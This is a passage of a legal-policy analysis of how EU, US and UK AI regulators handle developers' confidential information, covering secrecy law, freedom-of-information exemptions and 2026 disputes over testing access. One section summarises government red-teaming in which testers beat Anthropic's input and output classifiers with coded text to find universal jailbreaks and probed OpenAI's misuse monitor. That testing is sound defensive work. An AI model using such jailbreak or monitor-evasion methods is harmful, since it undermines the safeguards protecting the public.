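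In *Batchelor*, the court didn't decide whether the presumption for investigations applies to the EU's newer digital laws. ByteDance was suing the Commission at the time of the refusal, and the court relied on the exception that protects court proceedings. If an AI developer challenged a fine in court, the Commission could use the same exception to refuse access to internal documents that reveal its position in the dispute.

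### Requests about AI so far

None of the known requests about the EU's AI policy were for developers' secrets. In December 2025, someone used AsktheEU, a website for requests to EU institutions, to ask the AI Office which academics and other experts had helped write the Code of Practice. Veale requested the answers to a public consultation in *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*. In an older case, a nonprofit asked for documents about the proposal for the AI Act. The Commission identified 14 and refused to disclose two. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024) lists the dispute as settled by the Commission.

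No known court or Ombudsman ruling deals with a request for an AI developer's file. Journalists are likely to ask for the August 2026 information requests, so a ruling could come fairly soon. Until then, developers can mark secrets when they submit documents and explain the harm disclosure would cause. This would help the Commission defend a refusal even if a court rejected the presumption.

### National authorities, the AI Board and the scientific panel

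The AI Office works with authorities in all 27 member states and shares some of its information with them. Article 78(3) limits disclosure only when police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use certain high-risk AI systems. In those cases, officials must consult the national authority that supplied the confidential information, and the user of the system, before disclosing the information in a way that would endanger security. The paragraph doesn't give model developers a right to be consulted.

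Article 78(4) is broader and preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information despite the secrecy rules. It does not create a general power to share, so the Commission must find its authority to share elsewhere in the law.

The AI Office consults the AI Board before evaluating a model. Under Article 90 in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the Office must also inform the Board of measures under Articles 91 to 94, at least after an alert from the scientific panel. These rules do not require the Office to send the Board a developer's answers or weights. But the Commission's wish to test a model for a particular danger could itself interest competitors and investors. Many people may learn of it, though the secrecy duty covers them.

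National authorities may need more detail because they supervise many of the products that other companies build on general-purpose models. For example, if a company's software for sorting job applications uses Alder's model, a national authority that finds signs of discrimination may need to know how Alder tested the model. Under Article 88(2), the authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over Alder if this is necessary and proportionate. The 2024 version of Article 75(3) also let an authority investigating a high-risk system ask the AI Office for model information that it needed to complete the investigation and could not get otherwise. The amended Act still refers to that paragraph.

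Article 78 covers the national authority too, so Alder's documents keep their legal protection when they leave Brussels. But a second copy then exists, on another set of computers that must be secured. A journalist may also be able to request that copy under national law.

The AI Office can share information about AI systems more freely than information about models. Article 75a(7) lets the Office appoint outside experts and national investigators to help it supervise systems such as a developer's own chatbot. The Office must share what it learns from this monitoring with the relevant national authorities. The Act's rules on evaluating models contain no equally broad duty to share the results.

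The scientific panel is the most closely controlled recipient of confidential information. Even an alert from the panel to the AI Office doesn't make a developer's information public.

Confidential information could also leave the Office through a criminal investigation, because Article 78(4) preserves duties to provide information under member states' criminal law. A prosecutor who suspected that a developer had concealed a dangerous flaw could seek evidence from the Office, subject to the separate rules on when EU officials may testify.

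### Warning the public

Article 78(4) also preserves the authorities' rights and duties to issue warnings. If the AI Office learned that a model was helping criminals break into hospitals, it should be able to warn the hospitals.

A useful warning rarely needs to contain a trade secret. The Office could name the model, describe the danger and tell users what to change, without explaining how the developer trained it. It would be harder to warn about a technique that defeats a model's safeguards, because a detailed description would help people use it as well as block it. The Office could then give the details privately to the developer and the affected users, and publish a shorter version.

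The Commission decides what to publish, and Article 78 does not give the developer a fixed period in which to object. The case law suggests that the Commission should normally consult the developer before revealing a business secret, but there might be little time for this in an emergency. A developer can reduce the risk that a secret is revealed by proposing a warning when it reports an incident, since officials in a hurry may welcome a draft they can check and use.

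The Commission might also reveal information when it publishes a decision to fine a developer. The procedural regulation lets the Commission set a deadline for companies to identify business secrets in a decision. Alder and Birch could both ask for redactions. Birch should check even a decision against Alder carefully, because it might describe Birch's security measures as an example of good practice.

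### Sharing with regulators abroad

Under Article 78(5), the Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators when necessary and in line with the relevant international and trade agreements. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must also have a confidentiality arrangement with the foreign country that guarantees an "adequate level" of protection.

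The paragraph does not name any countries or explain what makes protection adequate. It also does not require the Commission to publish its arrangements or tell a developer before using one. A developer therefore cannot tell from the Act whether the Commission could send a file to the US or the UK today, and would have to ask the Commission which arrangements it has.

Article 78(5) also does not clearly cover the American and British testing bodies. It allows exchanges with "regulatory authorities", and neither CAISI nor AISI is a regulator. On the ordinary meaning of the words, an arrangement with either body would therefore not be enough, although the Commission could argue that the term covers any public body with a role in AI safety. The Commission could more easily exchange information with a consumer protection or data protection authority in either country, if a suitable arrangement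 existed.

A developer might sometimes want the AI Office to share its information. If CAISI had already tested a model for cyberattack risks, the developer could save time by letting the two bodies compare results. Its consent would remove most of the trade-secret objection, but the developer couldn't waive the protection of classified information or of the Commission's own investigation. The developer could also send the same report to both bodies itself, which would avoid Article 78(5) and let it decide what each receives.

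## The United States: what developers share by agreement and how it is protected

CAISI cannot require developers to share anything, so it obtains models and documents through voluntary agreements. General federal secrecy laws cover whatever it receives. Most of these laws are decades old and apply to drug formulas as well as AI models.

### What CAISI gets under its agreements

Five developers had signed agreements by May 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

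The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, often on versions that developers supplied with reduced or missing safeguards. Lending such a version is risky because anyone who gained access to it could get help that the public version refuses to give. According to NIST, the agreements also support testing in classified environments, so a developer's engineers may need a security clearance to learn the results.

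The texts of the agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI ever holds a copy of a model's weights, how long it keeps test results, or what it may pass to other agencies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a website section about the three newest agreements and did not explain why.

### Can a developer really decline?

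Developers have no legal duty to listen to CAISI, as Transformer notes. The June executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites them to join a "voluntary framework" for early government access. It adds that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The drawback for the government is that there will be gaps if major developers stay out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

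Refusing could still be uncomfortable for a developer. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models. This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit filed in a lawsuit against the government. BIS used an export-control power that it had never before applied to AI model access, and lifted the controls on June 30.

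Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the directive, so the directive was apparently not a punishment for secrecy. But a developer that wants to refuse a request from one Commerce Department office now knows that another can stop the sale of its models.

### The Trade Secrets Act

The main criminal law against leaks, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), prohibits federal officers and employees from disclosing certain business information they learned through their work, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. The penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine, or both, and a convicted official must also be removed from their job.

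Besides trade secrets, the Trade Secrets Act covers information about a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", and about its income and spending. A memo on how a developer supervises its safety tests could qualify as information about its operations, even if it had no value to competitors. The Act also covers what officials learn from their own examinations, so a CAISI employee who leaked the test score of an unreleased model would have difficulty arguing that the score belonged to the government and not to the developer.

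There are some serious limits:

- A statute, or a regulation based on one, can authorize disclosure, and the Act then does not apply.
- The Act applies to a person "being an officer or employee" of the United States, so it is doubtful whether it reaches someone who leaves CAISI for a rival developer and talks there.
- Contractors are mostly outside it, so the government has to impose secrecy on them by contract.

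A former official or a contractor who passed on a training method could still be prosecuted under the ordinary federal laws against trade-secret theft. Those laws carry much longer prison terms, but prosecutors would have to prove that the method met the strict legal definition of a trade secret.

Companies also have no right to sue under the Act, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). They can, however, ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information and argue that the release would violate the Act. This helps only if they hear about the release in advance. Prosecutions under the Act are rare, so its main effect is probably to make officials careful.

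### When someone requests the documents

CAISI is part of a federal agency, so anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The exemption that matters most to developers, Exemption 4, covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person or company.

The Supreme Court made this exemption much stronger in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a newspaper in South Dakota, had asked for the amounts that individual shops received through the food stamp programme. Under a test that lower courts had used since 1974, the government generally had to show that releasing information would cause a company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test because the words of the statute don't require such harm. It held that commercial information is confidential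 at least when two conditions are met:

1. The owner customarily and actually keeps it private.
2. The owner gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

The Court did not decide whether information can qualify without the second condition. A developer with a written confidentiality agreement doesn't need to worry about that question, but one that emails a document to a CAISI researcher after only an informal conversation might need to.

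Under the new test, even an embarrassing memo could be exempt if it is commercial and the developer has kept it private. The requester's best counterargument is a 2016 amendment to FOIA, which lets an agency withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Lower courts have differed on how this applies to Exemption 4. The Trade Secrets Act is a law that prohibits disclosure, so developers have a good argument that the amendment changes little for them.

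A bigger weakness is that Exemption 4 covers only information "obtained from a person", which excludes information the federal government generates. If a CAISI report describes a developer's training method, the exemption should cover that passage. It is harder to apply to a score that CAISI measured itself, unless releasing the score would reveal something the developer supplied. The agency would probably try another exemption, for example by treating the report as a draft or classifying it. Those exemptions mainly protect the government's interests, and the government can choose not to use them.

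Under Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, an agency that may have to release a company's confidential commercial information must normally notify the company and give it a reasonable time to object. If the agency disagrees with the objection, it must explain why in writing and give the company enough time before the release to go to court. The agency can skip the notice if it has already decided to withhold the document. The order sets no fixed number of days and leaves the details to each agency's own rules.

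These protections do not stop Congress from obtaining the information, because FOIA expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from it. A committee can demand a CAISI report and decide for itself how much to publish.

### A stronger rule for joint research

Federal laboratories that do research with companies have their own confidentiality rule in 15 U.S.C. 3710a. It applies to cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which a laboratory contributes staff, equipment or facilities, but no money, to a joint project.

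Under a CRADA, the laboratory may not disclose the partner's trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It can also withhold its own findings from the project for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. A test score would fit this description well, so a CRADA could close the gap in Exemption 4.

My guess is that CAISI's testing agreements with developers are not CRADAs, but the evidence is thin. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships as updated memoranda of understanding. NIST uses the term CRADA for CAISI's agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, which suggests that it would have used the term for the developer agreements too if it applied. But an agreement's title doesn't settle its legal nature, and joint testing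 with contributions from both sides could meet the statute's definition under any name. A developer that is still negotiating could ask for a CRADA.

Another special rule covers cybersecurity information. In July 2026 the government launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share software flaws, many of which AI models can now find. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits over this sharing and exempts threat information shared under the Act from FOIA. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), these protections lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and Congress has since renewed them only for short periods. A developer would want to check that they are in force before sharing anything.

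### What a developer can do after a leak

Under the June order, early access will be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. But like most executive orders, it states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer has to seek any remedy outside the order.

A developer whose trade secrets the government discloses might sue for damages. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a federal appeals court let a drug company pursue such a claim after the Food and Drug Administration had posted the company's trade secrets online for about five months. A developer might also argue that the government has taken its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses one after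 explicitly guaranteeing confidentiality. A written promise of confidentiality matters because the Court rejected the claim for data that Monsanto had submitted without such a guarantee.

If the agreement is a binding contract, the developer could also sue for breach. Memoranda of understanding are often not binding, which is another reason the type of agreement matters.

Any of these cases could take years, whereas a developer can stop supplying models at once.

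### The dispute over the secret testing framework

The administration's secrecy about AI testing became a public issue in June 2026. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that the reports help American developers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. NIST's later assessments of Chinese models indicate that the pause was either partial or temporary.

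The June order also set an August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework. The White House announced on August 3 that it had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

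Some of the framework's contents leaked anyway. Protect Democracy's memorandum, citing Axios, describes a 30-day government review in a high-security environment that logs all access to the model. Even the developer's employees would have restricted access during the review. The framework applies only to closed models. These protections sound sensible, but a developer outside the process has no official text to check them against.

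On August 7, Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority the government relied on. It did not ask for classified material. It sued on September 1, according to its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), arguing in part that a state legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal rules.

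On September 9, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House framework published, and that the government had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the White House had still not released it.

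The first documents arrived within two weeks of the lawsuit. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. Marcus could learn little from them except that two White House technology officials had been part of the conversation.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. But on October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. One of the records was the framework itself, a seven-page Word document dated July 31.

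### Whose secrets did the government protect?

The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 for the framework. The table shows what they cover, with Exemption 4 for comparison.

| FOIA exemption | What it covers | Whose secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | The government's |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects | Depends on the statute |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information | Companies' |
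| 5 | Internal government drafts, discussions and legal advice | The government's |

Exemption 4 is not among the three. So the government was mostly protecting its own secrets, unless the statute behind Exemption 3 protects companies. This makes sense because the framework is seven pages of rules written by officials, which are unlikely to include a company's training method.

The government might have had stronger grounds for withholding some of the other records. Protect Democracy had asked for the names of the "trusted partners" that get early access to new models, and a company could have commercial reasons to keep its place on that list private. Even then, the government could have redacted the names and released the rules.

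The government's reasons for withholding the framework have some weak points. Exemption 1 applies only to information that officials have properly classified, and in August a White House official described the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it later. Or the framework may contain a classified passage, such as the threshold at which it covers a model, but a single passage would not justify withholding all seven pages.

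Exemption 5 also fits the framework poorly. It covers communications within and between agencies, and in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to extend it to documents exchanged with outside parties pursuing their own interests. The White House went through the framework on August 4 with AI companies, which have such interests. The exemption's protection for internal deliberation also doesn't normally cover a policy the government has finished and adopted. It fits the seven-page draft executive order, which the government also withheld, much better.

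I think Protect Democracy has the better argument on Exemption 5. A court's ruling on Exemption 1 is harder to predict because judges usually defer to the government on national security.

Publishing the framework would probably help developers. A developer needs to read its rules on confidentiality and nondisclosure before deciding whether to take part, but at the moment only companies already in the process can read them.

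### Who inside the government sees the data

Secrecy law mostly restricts disclosure to outsiders. If a CAISI official gives a test result to another federal official who needs it for their work, that is unlikely to be a crime under the Trade Secrets Act. The main limits on sharing within the government are therefore any restrictions in the agreements and the duty of every federal employee who reads the result to keep it confidential.

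This is why CAISI's reported move towards the White House matters to developers. According to a November 8 Associated Press story on ABC News, CAISI now reports informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politicians could alter or mute its findings, while others think the change could bring it more prominence and money. The story is about CAISI's independence rather than developers' secrets, but CAISI's supervisors will presumably want to see some of its results.

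Reuters, citing The Information, wrote in October that the three officials due to move would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. President Trump had also just made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the administration's AI czar. Officials in the White House and the intelligence services may therefore see a developer's test results.

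Those readers are federal officials, so the Trade Secrets Act applies to them. FOIA also applies to the two White House offices, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. It does not apply to the president's closest advisers, whose files come under a separate law that keeps them from the public for years after a president leaves office. A developer's document might therefore be better protected from a journalist's request if one of those advisers holds it than if NIST does.

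The greater danger probably comes from people who advise the president without working for the government. Transformer reports that several business leaders had a say in June's decision on Anthropic's models. An official who described an unreleased model to one of them might be breaking the law, but the Trade Secrets Act would not cover the business leader, who could be a competitor or invest in one.

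The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors, and that companies in the voluntary framework may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and tests.

### Where the United States can compel disclosure

Other American authorities have the powers that CAISI lacks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents and testimony from almost any company. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

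A company can ask the FTC to limit or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand, so the company gets a hearing before a judge.

The FTC's confidentiality rules are stricter than those that protect CAISI's files. Under 15 U.S.C. 57b-2, documents that a company produces under compulsion in an investigation, or volunteers in place of a compulsory demand, are exempt from FOIA. The FTC generally can't show them to outsiders without the company's consent, and an employee who leaks them can go to prison for up to a year. But the FTC may use them as evidence in a case against the company and share them with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential. It may also share them with Congress, but must then tell the company.

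The FTC could also learn of a developer's test results from CAISI, because no general law prevents one federal agency from passing a test report to another. If CAISI found that a model often ignored its safeguards, and the developer had advertised that model as safe, the FTC would have a strong interest in the report. An agreement with CAISI could prohibit such sharing, but the FTC could still demand the developer's own copy.

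President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used emergency production powers to require AI developers to report on large training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and no federal rule has replaced it.

California has filled some of the gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. They must:

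- publish a framework on how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- regularly send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

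The last duty gives California information about models that may never have been released to the public. But the state does not get the models themselves, and it has no testing power like the one in Article 92 of the EU's AI Act.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. The state can pass incident reports on to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The federal government could therefore receive a report that the developer would not have chosen to share with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer for each violation,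 which is a small amount for a large AI company.

New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027.

### What the bills in Congress would change

The most modest bill is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026. According to Transformer, it would write CAISI's existence and tasks into law, raise its funding to $20 million, and order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and get more authority. Developers could still refuse to cooperate. But a future administration would find it harder to abolish the centre or reassign its work, so developers would know better who will hold their information in a few years.

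The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST, while keeping it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license private organizations to audit developers' models. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. When Transformer described the draft in July, the bill's sponsors had not introduced it, and most Democrats opposed its limits on state AI laws.

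Compulsory audits would give private auditors access to developers' secrets. The auditors' staff would not be federal employees, so the Trade Secrets Act would not cover them, and FOIA would not generally apply to documents that stayed in the auditors' files. Developers would depend on their contracts with the auditors and on any secrecy rules that Congress or CAISI attached to the licence. They would also face the risk, as with the EU's outside experts, that auditors would move to rivals.

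Other proposals would make testing compulsory. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require evaluations of certain models before their release. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote a letter urging the administration to adopt mandatory safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

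## The United Kingdom: voluntary access and general secrecy law

AISI, like CAISI, depends on developers' consent for access. No British AI statute empowers it to demand information or imposes a secrecy duty on it. What developers share is protected by older, more general law, mainly contract, the law of confidence, civil service rules and the Official Secrets Act 1989.

AISI changed departments in 2026, when the government divided the work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among three others. AISI went to the Cabinet Office, according to its government page, *AI Security Institute*. The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, so AISI is now closer to political leaders. Both departments are part of the Crown, so the move should not weaken any promise of confidentiality, but it may change which officials and ministers see AISI's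 findings.

### What AISI gets from developers

AISI mainly gets models to test before their release. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs on July 8, 2026 that AISI already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). In June, another minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

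Some of this access goes much deeper than a customer's. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described how they had worked with AISI and CAISI on their safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* adds that both companies provided "non-public tooling and safeguard details". Tom Whittaker, a lawyer, summarizes the companies' accounts in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*:

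- Anthropic let the two institutes attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers got past them with coded text, among other methods, and found universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat safeguards on many topics at once. Anthropic changed the design of the filters as a result.
- OpenAI gave AISI versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent that did not refuse harmful requests. It also let AISI read the written reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI made fixes.

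A leak of this material could be worse than a leak of ordinary business secrets. Criminals can use a working universal jailbreak until the developer blocks it, and a description of how a filter works helps attackers look for new jailbreaks.

The terms of access are mostly secret. The government has published a broad memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, but it is not legally binding and does not set detailed rules for testing. Outsiders cannot tell how long AISI keeps a developer's files, whether it ever holds model weights, or which other agencies may read its results.

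### How AISI lost access in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without first giving it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Only a set of American organizations received the model, which had relaxed safeguards. Kelly (2026) describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week, so it had not lost all access.

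The explanation came later that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico first reported the request, citing an unnamed senior official and a person familiar with the matter (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

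In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) links the request to three models that the companies launched on September 22: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Once these were public, AISI could presumably test them like any other customer, but it would have lost the chance to test them before release and probably access to the versions without safeguards.

The American official said the request reflected "our policy with every new frontier model". Unless that policy had exceptions, US testers must have finished with Mythos and Fable before AISI got early access to them. The official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Nobody accused AISI of leaking, so a stricter British secrecy law would probably not have changed the decision.

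The White House dropped the request within weeks, according to an October 11 Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies had confirmed this when the Straits Times article appeared. The reversal lets developers share models with AISI again but does not require them to.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the June executive order supports a state's claim to assess a model before anyone else. A developer's willingness to share with AISI is therefore not always enough, because the developer's own government may object.

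### Contract and the law of confidence

If AISI's agreements are binding contracts, a developer can sue for damages when AISI breaks one. A contract can also fill gaps in general law, for example by setting a date for deleting test data or naming the people who may read it. A non-binding memorandum can't do this by itself, but it can help prove that the developer shared its information in confidence.

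That proof matters because English law protects confidences even without a contract. Under *Coco v Clark* (1968), a case about a moped engine, the person suing must normally show three things:

1. The information has the necessary quality of confidence, so it is neither public nor trivial.
2. The recipient got it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence.
3. The recipient used or disclosed it without permission, to the owner's detriment.

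A developer that gives AISI an unpublished description of its filters should easily meet the first two conditions. The information doesn't need to derive commercial value from being secret, so the law of confidence can protect an embarrassing memo as well as a training method. The law can also bind a rival who receives a leaked document and knows it is confidential.

In *Ingenious Media v HMRC* (2016), the Supreme Court applied the related principle that a public body receiving confidential information for a public purpose generally owes a duty not to use it for other purposes. The court held that a senior tax official had acted unlawfully by telling two journalists, off the record, what he thought of a businessman and his film investment schemes. Tax officials also have a statutory duty of secrecy, but the principle applies beyond tax.

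This gives developers some protection against reuse within the government. If AISI obtained a test log to study cyberattack risks, it could probably discuss the log with the government's cybersecurity experts. It would find it harder to justify giving the log to an authority investigating the developer's prices. The principle also covers information that *relates to* a company, which should help protect test scores AISI produced itself.

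The main remedies for breach of confidence are damages, payment of the profits made from the information, and an injunction, which is a court order to stop. An injunction is the most valuable if the secret is not out yet, but courts can't issue one against the Crown in ordinary civil claims. They can only declare the developer's rights instead, which a government department would normally respect. A developer can also seek judicial review, a procedure for challenging official decisions, in which a court can order a minister to stop.

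The law of confidence has a public interest defence. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. Drivers could be convicted on the machines' readings, and the Court of Appeal allowed the newspaper to publish. A memo showing that a developer had ignored a dangerous fault in a widely used model would raise much the same issue, whereas a description of its training data mix would not.

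### The 2018 trade secrets regulations

The Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018 put the EU's Trade Secrets Directive into UK law and stayed in force after Brexit. Closed weights and most unpublished training methods would meet their definition of a trade secret.

The regulations mainly add procedure to the law of confidence. A court can keep the secret out of public hearings and documents, so the developer can sue without making it public. When setting damages, the court can consider the developer's lost profits and the other side's unfair gains. The developer generally has six years to sue in England and five in Scotland.

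Courts can also order the recall or destruction of goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. This works well for a machine built from a stolen design, but it is unclear whether an AI model that a rival offers online counts as "goods". A developer whose training method leaked might therefore have to rely on an ordinary injunction against the rival.

### Civil servants and criminal law

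AISI's staff are civil servants, so the Civil Service Code forbids them from disclosing official information without authority, even after they leave. The duty covers everything from model weights to the date of a meeting, whether or not the information has commercial value. The government can discipline or dismiss serving staff who breach it, but this does not compensate the developer.

The government's business appointment rules restrict the jobs that former civil servants can take, in some cases for up to two years. The department can delay a move or attach conditions, such as a ban on working on certain projects. These rules matter at AISI because the companies that build advanced models also want to hire people who can test them.

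The Official Secrets Act 1989 provides criminal penalties, with a maximum of two years in prison. It applies to government contractors as well as officials, and continues to apply after they leave. But it protects only certain kinds of information, and commercial secrets as such are not among them. For AISI, the relevant categories are probably these:

- security and intelligence, if AISI's work supports the intelligence services;
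- defence;
- international relations, including confidential information from a foreign government such as the US;
- information whose disclosure would be likely to lead to a crime or hinder the police.

For most of these categories, prosecutors must show that an official's disclosure was damaging. The fourth category could cover a universal jailbreak that helps people make weapons or break into computers. None of the categories would cover a developer's planned release date.

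English law has no general crime of stealing a trade secret, although an official who sold one might face prosecution for fraud or bribery. The National Security Act 2023 created an offence of obtaining or disclosing trade secrets for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. If a foreign spy persuaded an AISI contractor to copy a developer's weights, this would be the obvious law to use. It would not cover a leak to an ordinary competitor, because no foreign power would be involved.

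### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to government departments, so people who want AISI's records now have to ask the Cabinet Office. Requesters can live anywhere and don't have to give a reason. The department normally has 20 working days to answer and can take longer if it needs to weigh the public interest.

Officials can withhold information under the Act's absolute exemptions without weighing the public interest. Under its qualified exemptions, they must disclose the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it.

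| Section | What it covers | Public interest test in the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| 22A | Unfinished research that the government means to publish, if early release would cause harm | Yes |
| 23 | Information from or about the intelligence services | No |
| 24 | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 41 | Information from someone else that the department can't disclose without an actionable breach of confidence | No |
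| 43 | Trade secrets, and information likely to harm someone's commercial interests | Yes |

Section 41 is the best protection for a document that a developer gave to AISI. Officials still have to consider the public interest indirectly, because a breach of confidence isn't actionable if a public interest defence would succeed. But they start from a presumption of secrecy, whereas under section 43 they start from a presumption of disclosure.

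Like Exemption 4 in the US, section 41 covers only information the department obtained from someone else, so AISI's own test scores may not qualify. The Cabinet Office might then use section 43, or section 22A if AISI planned to publish the research. For a test of hacking ability, it could invoke section 24 by arguing that disclosure would endanger national security. A minister can sign a certificate to support that claim, but the department must still weigh the public interest.

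Section 23 could also matter, because AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The section exempts information that GCHQ supplied directly or indirectly, and officials don't have to show that disclosure would cause harm.

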